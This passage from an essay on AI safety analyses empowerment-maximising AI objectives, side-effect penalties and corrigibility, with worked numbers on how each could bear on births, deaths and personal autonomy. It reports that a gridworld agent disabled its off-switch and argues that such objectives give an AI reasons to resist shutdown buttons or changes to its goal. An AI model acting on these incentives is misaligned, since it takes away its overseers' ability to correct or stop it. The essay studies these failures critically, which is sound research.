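Mitelut and colleagues also ran simple simulations in which an AI made truthful recommendations and never coerced anyone. Small random differences in early results still grew into lasting biases in what the simulated people chose. When the AI could affect people's values, those values changed drastically even though its influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences. The simulations illustrate a mechanism but do not measure how strongly real assistants affect real people.

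Mitelut and colleagues score agency separately from the task. They add up the values of a person's goals, counting only goals that promote wellbeing, and give less weight to any goal whose value an action lowers. Suppose two goals are worth 5 each, and an action raises one to 8 and lowers the other to 3. The unweighted total rises from 10 to 11. If the lowered goal has a weight of 0.5, the total falls to 9.5, so the action counts as a loss.

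The formula fails when a goal disappears completely. If one goal rises to 11 and the other falls to zero, the weight multiplies zero and has no effect, so the total still rises from 10 to 11. Yet Mitelut and colleagues introduced the weight to stop large gains in some goals from justifying the complete loss of others. Penalising the amount lost would avoid the problem.

An AI that maximises empowerment doesn't need people's approval, so it has no incentive to make them want less or become easier to please, which is the pressure Mitelut and colleagues describe. It does have an incentive to make people more capable, more patient and less willing to use up their options. Many people would prefer that kind of influence, but it could still change them without their agreement.

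### Having options and governing one's own life

Philosophers usually mean more by autonomy than having many options. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz describes autonomous people as part authors of their own lives. They need the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

Raz imagines a man who has fallen into a pit and is trapped there. He has enough food, and he can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. Raz denies that this man is autonomous, because none of his choices matter much. If a list of goals included 1,000 variations on such choices, the man would have about 10 bits of goal-attainment power. To shorten the list, designers would have to judge which choices matter.

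Raz's condition of independence is harder to add to an option measure. Suppose an AI uses half-truths to persuade a woman to give up music, and she remains free to return to it at any time. Her options are the same as before, and she may be happy with her new career. She has still lost some control over her life, because the AI bypassed her judgement to bring about the decision. The score doesn't reflect this loss, because it depends on what she could achieve from now on and not on how she came to choose.

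Philip Pettit adds a concern about who holds power over whom. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Mitelut and colleagues borrow this idea, which Pettit calls non-domination, for their definition of agency. But they describe agency as having several valuable goals to choose from, which is closer to a count of options than to non-domination.

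Pettit's test is hard for a powerful AI to pass, even if its objective is generous. Heitzig and Potham expect that their robot might gain more power than it gives. For example, if it does research and shares the results, only the robot may understand some of them. Everyone's score could rise while the robot's ability to interfere grew faster. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem if human power is rising too. On Pettit's view it would be, because people would keep their options only as long as the robot let them.

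Binding commitments could reduce that dependence, but the robot makes only the commitments that score best under its objective. If a person wanted a guarantee that the robot would never interfere with their decisions about work, medical treatment or family, the robot would give it only if doing so raised the score.

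## Changes to the objective meant to prevent these effects

Much of the pressure on births and personal choices comes from an AI maximising a score. Designers could instead give the AI an ordinary task and penalise it for options it destroys while doing that task. It would then gain nothing by creating or removing people as an end in itself.

### Penalties for lost options

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty called attainable utility preservation. The AI has a main reward R for its task, plus a list of auxiliary reward functions that it does not pursue. For each auxiliary function i, Q_i(s, a) is how much of that reward the AI could still collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued function i as well as possible. The penalty compares acting with doing nothing:

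penalty = sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty / scale

The scale is the sum of Q_i(s, nothing), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the AI could collect 10 units of each of two auxiliary rewards by doing nothing, and taking some action would change these amounts to 12 and 5. The penalty is 2 + 5 = 7 and the scale is 20, so with λ = 0.67 the action reduces the main reward by 0.67 × 7/20, or about 0.23 units.

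Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, look at states instead of rewards:

penalty = average over all states x of max(R(baseline, x) − R(now, x), 0)

Here R(s, x) is the discounted chance that the AI would get from state s to state x if it tried, and the baseline is a state chosen for comparison. Suppose an AI's model has ten states, and a particular child has been born in five of them. The AI could reach all ten before the child's conception, but after the birth it can no longer reach the five in which the child was never born. Ignoring discounting, the penalty is 0.5.

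Relative reachability counts only losses, so a new option cannot offset a lost one. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a penalty on lost empowerment would miss an AI that destroyed one thing and supplied another, because total empowerment could stay the same. Under goal-attainment power, but not relative reachability, a few extra options for a neighbour can offset a birth ban.

### What the AI's effects are compared with

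The treatment of births and deaths depends heavily on the baseline. Neither paper discusses births, but their formulas have these consequences:

| Baseline | Birth or death the AI had no part in | Birth or death the AI caused |
|---|---|---|
| The state when the AI started | Penalty at every later step | Penalty at every later step |
| The state if the AI had never acted | No penalty | Penalty at every later step |
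| The state if the AI had skipped only its latest action | No penalty | One penalty, when the AI acts |

If the baseline is the starting state, the AI has a reason to prevent ordinary births and deaths. Krakovna and colleagues observed similar interference in a simulated sushi restaurant, where the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a hungry customer from eating it.

If the baseline is a world in which the AI never acted, the AI can have a reason to undo its own good work. In another simulation, an agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back so that it broke as it would have anyway. A medical AI with this baseline could be rewarded for saving a patient and then penalised for as long as the patient lived. If it had helped to bring about a birth and its model recorded only who was alive, the child's death could reduce its penalty.

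Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes the incentive to undo things, but the AI has to look far enough ahead. A fertility treatment has no immediate visible effect, so the AI must simulate what happens if it treats the patient and then does nothing, and compare that with never treating her. If the simulation stops before the birth, the AI won't count it. Doing nothing can also be a poor standard for comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI driving on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty. If an AI runs a hospital's ventilators, doing nothing leads to deaths, so the penalty would not discourage it from causing the same deaths another way.

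Turner and colleagues tested their method in five small grids. The full version passed all five tests, including one in which touching a pacing human removed him from the grid. A version that penalised only losses disabled its off-switch, because staying on increased what it could achieve. Penalising gains as well fixed this, but it also discourages useful changes. A cure, a school or a supply of contraceptives can alter how many children people have, so a strong penalty would discourage an AI from providing any of them.

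Both penalties also measure what the AI can achieve, not what people can. The penalty for giving a woman fertility treatment is the same whether she asked for it or the AI forced it on her, provided the later states are the same. Yang and colleagues also point out that a state can remain reachable even though a person's own actions no longer determine whether it comes about. If an AI decided by lottery who would have children, families of every size could remain possible while parents lost all control. Designers could apply these penalties to people's own goals instead, but the experiments in the two papers used only agents protecting what they themselves could achieve in grid environments.

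### A floor under long-term power

Heitzig and Potham suggest using their measure as a limit on an AI that pursues some other aim. In an appendix, they allow an action only if

expected value of 2^(−L) in the next state ≤ 2^(−ηP) / (1 − γ)

Here L is long-run aggregate power, P is aggregate power now and γ is the AI's discount factor. When ξ, η and ρ are all 1, the rule requires the discounted average of the sum inside P to stay at or below its present value, because a larger sum means less power.

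The floor on power removes the pressure to raise the score forever. Once an action keeps power above the floor, the AI gains nothing from shrinking the population further or making people save more. But the floor still contains P, so it still ranks population sizes whenever an action brings power close to the floor.

The table uses the earlier example of eight people with 10 bits each. It assumes that each change is immediate and permanent, that a mandate or ban takes one bit from one parent, and that the formula leaves out the dead. Heitzig and Potham do not work through these cases.

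| Change | Unborn left out | One unborn person listed at zero bits |
|---|---|---|
| Freely chosen birth | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Forced birth | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Ban that prevents a birth | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Death of one person | Allowed | Allowed |

Heitzig and Potham warn that requiring power not to decrease might make the problem impossible to solve. One ordinary birth is enough to do this if the unborn are left out and a couple will have a child unless the AI stops them, because the AI can then neither allow the birth nor ban it. The birth becomes permissible if everyone has at least 0.17 bits more power than before. In a population growing by 1% a year, each person's power would have to rise by about 0.014 bits a year.

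If the unborn person is on the list, bringing about that one birth would allow the AI to cut all nine people's empowerment to 3.2 bits without breaking the rule.

The limit applies to the aggregate, so it does not protect any one person's choices. It would allow a ban on one parent if the ban prevented no births and the other seven people each gained 0.22 bits. The comparison is also always with the present, so after an accident reduces people's power, the AI only has to maintain the lower level. The right-hand side is calculated as if the present level continued forever, which makes futures that end early look acceptable. With a discount factor of 0.99, if the process stopped after 50 steps, everyone could lose about 1.3 bits until then without breaching the limit. Heitzig and Potham offer the constraint as one possible version and analyse only an AI that softly maximises L.

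### Changing whose options count

Designers could limit P to people alive when the AI starts and score them at zero after they die. In the eight-person example, requiring a parent to have a child or forbidding it would take one bit from that parent and lower P from 7 to 6.83. Free choice would therefore score highest whether or not the parent wanted a child.

That result holds only if the child does not affect anyone on the list. If raising the child would reduce the parent's other options by more than one bit, P would be higher with a ban. If the listed people needed younger carers, P would be higher with a mandate once each of the other seven gained more than 0.22 bits. The AI would no longer treat a birth as good or bad in itself, but it could still favour or oppose births because of how children affect the people on the list.

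If the designers wanted to add children to the list at birth, an AI planning for the people currently on it would have a reason to resist, because after the change it would divert resources to people who do not count yet. Heitzig and Potham do not discuss restricting the objective to a list of people, and no experiment with empowering assistants has tested it.

Yang and colleagues write the objective for two people as the user's empowerment plus λ times the bystander's. With equal weights (λ = 1), this objective helped the bystander in about half of the layouts where an assistant that served only the user had caused harm. If λ is ½, a gain of one bit for the user can outweigh a loss of almost two bits for the bystander.

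Summing over everyone affected would deal with the neglect of outsiders but would again reward the assistant for creating people. At λ = ½, a newcomer with 10 bits of empowerment would add 5 to the score. Designers could instead forbid the assistant from leaving any bystander worse off than a reference assistant would. But a child who would exist under only one of the two assistants would have only one score, so the comparison couldn't be made.

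### Choosing good actions without always choosing the best

Soft maximisation keeps the same ranking of outcomes but changes how closely the AI follows it. In the 2026 version, each additional bit of long-run score multiplies the odds of choosing an action by 2^β. With β = 5, an action that scores one bit higher than another is 32 times as likely to be chosen. Heitzig and Potham want β low enough to limit the damage from actions that only seem empowering, but high enough to discourage actions that the formula correctly identifies as harmful.

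How well the safeguard works depends on how the model divides up the possible actions. If one action scores slightly higher than 1,000 equally scored alternatives, the AI chooses it only about 3% of the time. But if the model lists 100 slightly different ways to enforce a birth mandate, their combined odds are 100 times those of a single entry. Small risks also accumulate, so a 0.1% chance of a coercive action each day becomes a 31% chance of at least one over a year.

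Quantilization, a related method, has the AI choose from a top fraction of actions instead of always taking the best one. Krakovna and colleagues note that quantilization can help prevent side effects but provides no way to measure them. Soft maximisation likewise makes an extreme population policy less likely but does not show what is wrong with it.

Heitzig and Potham raised β from 1 to 5 as the robot learned in their locked-door simulation. The robot had few available plans in that grid that looked empowering but were harmful, so its success there is weak evidence that a finite β would prevent such plans.

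### Planning for the robot's own failure

An AI that does everything for people may leave them helpless if it stops working. To discourage this, Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a chance of failure to the AI's model of the world. At each step, the modelled robot might break down and do nothing, either permanently or for a while. They want this chance to be greater than 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, so if γ is 0.99, the chance would be above 1% per step.

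Suppose a robot can either do a person's work or teach the person. Doing the work gives the person 12 bits while the robot runs and 4 bits after it breaks. Teaching gives 10 bits while it runs and 8 afterwards. If the robot could never fail, it would do the work. With a 2% chance of permanent failure per step, and ξ and η set to 1, the long-run penalty for doing the work is about 14 times the penalty for teaching. The robot would do the work, and leave the person dependent on it, only if the chance of failure per step were below about 1 in 8,000.

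In a more pessimistic version, the robot might become corrupted and work to reduce human power. The calculation reverses the sign of power in those states, then reverses it again when the intact robot evaluates the risk. This would give an intact robot a reason not to gain abilities that a corrupted one could use against people. It might also make a working destroy button more valuable, though Heitzig and Potham do not calculate this.

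The change gives the robot a reason to keep enough people who can grow food, care for the old and run a hospital without its help. That works against shrinking the population, but it could also favour pressuring people to have children. The change also fails in the worst case if the formula leaves out the dead, because people who die when the robot fails are no longer counted. Heitzig and Potham expect the change to prevent excessive dependence, but they do not report testing it.

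### Rights over reproduction and the body

None of these changes gives special protection to decisions about having children. Designers could add it by giving certain goals more weight in the individual score. If a person can reach 1,000 goals for certain and "have a child" has a weight of 999, losing that goal lowers the score by a full bit, compared with 0.0014 bits under equal weights. "Remain childless" would need a large weight as well. The designers would have to abandon the neutrality axiom, and large enough gains to other people could still outweigh the loss.

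A strict rule could block that trade by forbidding the AI to lower anyone's chance of having a child, or of avoiding one, below what it would be if the AI did nothing. But raising one partner's chance of avoiding a child can lower the other's chance of having one. The rule would therefore stop the AI from supplying contraception that a woman could conceal from her husband, as in the Zambian trial.

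A consent rule would avoid this problem because it would limit what the AI may do to a person but would not guarantee that person a particular outcome. It could prohibit the AI from operating on people, confining them or interfering with their medicines without their consent. The woman could then accept contraception without her husband's permission. In the case of the eight people, the rule would forbid the mandate even where the mandate raised P from about zero to 6.68.

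A rule protecting reproductive rights needs careful wording, because an AI told to minimise violations would fully achieve its goal in a world without people. D'Alessandro's example of an AI that sterilises everyone to prevent its own future wrongdoing shows how a prohibition can become such a goal. The rule also needs a tolerance for risk, since almost any action has some chance of leading to harm. A tolerance of one in a million per person would still allow about 8,000 expected violations among eight billion people.

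Under a consent rule, an AI's objective would still favour the same population size, and the AI could pursue it by withholding schooling, subsidising one way of life, or persuading people until they agreed. After their simulations of changing values, Mitelut and colleagues suggest hard-coded limits on how much an AI can influence what people value, which would make consent more meaningful. They also propose research on "algorithmic foundations of human rights", but don't offer a finished rule. They acknowledge the objection that evaluating everyone's agency would take too much computation.

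Rights have drawbacks even when they work as intended. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that protecting a minimum of personal choice can conflict with always choosing outcomes that everyone prefers. Protecting a right to refuse an operation sometimes means accepting a lower score for everyone, including the person who refuses.

### Learning what people want

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) introduced assistance games, in which a robot learns a person's goals through interaction. The person and the robot share one reward function, but only the person knows it. This addresses the problem that people lose some options by using them, because the robot is rewarded when the person gets what they want, even if they have fewer choices afterwards.

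Heitzig and Potham suggest combining this approach with their own by weighting each goal in the individual score by its likelihood. Faster learning would make the robot behave more like an ordinary assistant, and faster "unlearning" would return it towards neutrality.

Suppose a person's only two possible goals are to have a child and to remain childless, and they can reach either for certain. If the robot weights the goals equally, a ban on having children and a mandate to have them each reduce the person's measured empowerment by one bit. If the robot becomes 90% confident that the person wants a child and weights the goals accordingly, a ban reduces it by 3.3 bits and a mandate by only 0.15. If the robot's belief then moves a tenth of the way back towards 50% each year, a mandate reduces it by 0.44 bits after five years. The rate of this unlearning would determine how well the robot protects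 people who change their minds about parenthood.

This mixture changes each person's score but not how the AI combines scores, so P still penalises adding a person if it leaves out the unborn. An assistance game with many people also needs a rule for combining their rewards, and a robot cannot learn the wishes of people who do not yet exist. It may also learn the wrong thing, because the approach relies on the designers having described the possible human reward functions correctly, as Ryan Carey shows in work that Turner and colleagues cite.

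Another combination would let the robot assist its current user as long as aggregate long-term power stayed above the floor. A person's wish to spend their savings or have a child would then count directly. But the floor would still treat additional people the same way it does when used alone. Heitzig and Potham suggest both combinations but don't simulate either.

### Accepting correction as the only goal

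Max Harms proposes giving an AI the single overriding aim of being corrigible, or open to correction by the people in charge of it. In his account, a corrigible AI treats itself as a possibly flawed tool and helps those people find and fix its mistakes. Ram Potham and Harms apply the idea to large general-purpose models in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025).

The only empowerment in Harms's target is power over the AI itself. An AI that increases someone's options in general might give them wealth, education and a longer life while making itself impossible to change. It would also have a reason to resist if that person wanted fewer options. A corrigible AI would not push unwanted options on its principals, and it would have to preserve their ability to redirect it even when its help was very valuable to them.

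The "singular" part of the proposal is meant to prevent conflicts between goals. If an AI also cares about some outcome in the world, it has a reason to resist any correction that would make the outcome less likely. For example, an AI that values its own help to people can have a reason to disable the pause and destroy buttons. Harms also hopes that a slightly flawed corrigible AI would help its principals notice the flaw, so that small errors in training would shrink over time.

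Potham also co-wrote the two papers on goal-attainment power, which take the opposite approach. Heitzig and Potham want openness to correction to emerge from a single objective about human power rather than be specified separately.

A corrigible AI would have no preference of its own about population size, because its aim doesn't refer to how many people exist, but it would still act on the preferences of its principals. A corrigible AI working for Ceaușescu's government could have enforced the abortion ban more effectively than officials did, and one working for India's government during the Emergency could have helped to meet the sterilisation quotas. It would protect people outside the chain of command only if their rulers wanted it to. The proposal still needs experimental support, and Potham and Harms set out a research agenda for training and testing corrigible models.

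### Independent tests

Heitzig and Potham call for thorough, independent red-teaming, in which other researchers try to make a system fail. As of October 2026, no independent test of their design seems to have appeared. The 2026 paper by Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig examines the measure's mathematics, but Heitzig helped create the measure.

Heitzig and Potham point to errors in the AI's world model and its set of goals, and also to predictions that change the outcome they predict. An AI that expected few births might stop training midwives and close maternity wards. If couples then decided against having children, the forecast would come true. Heitzig and Potham suggest that counterfactual questions might help, such as asking how many children people would have if nobody acted on the forecast.
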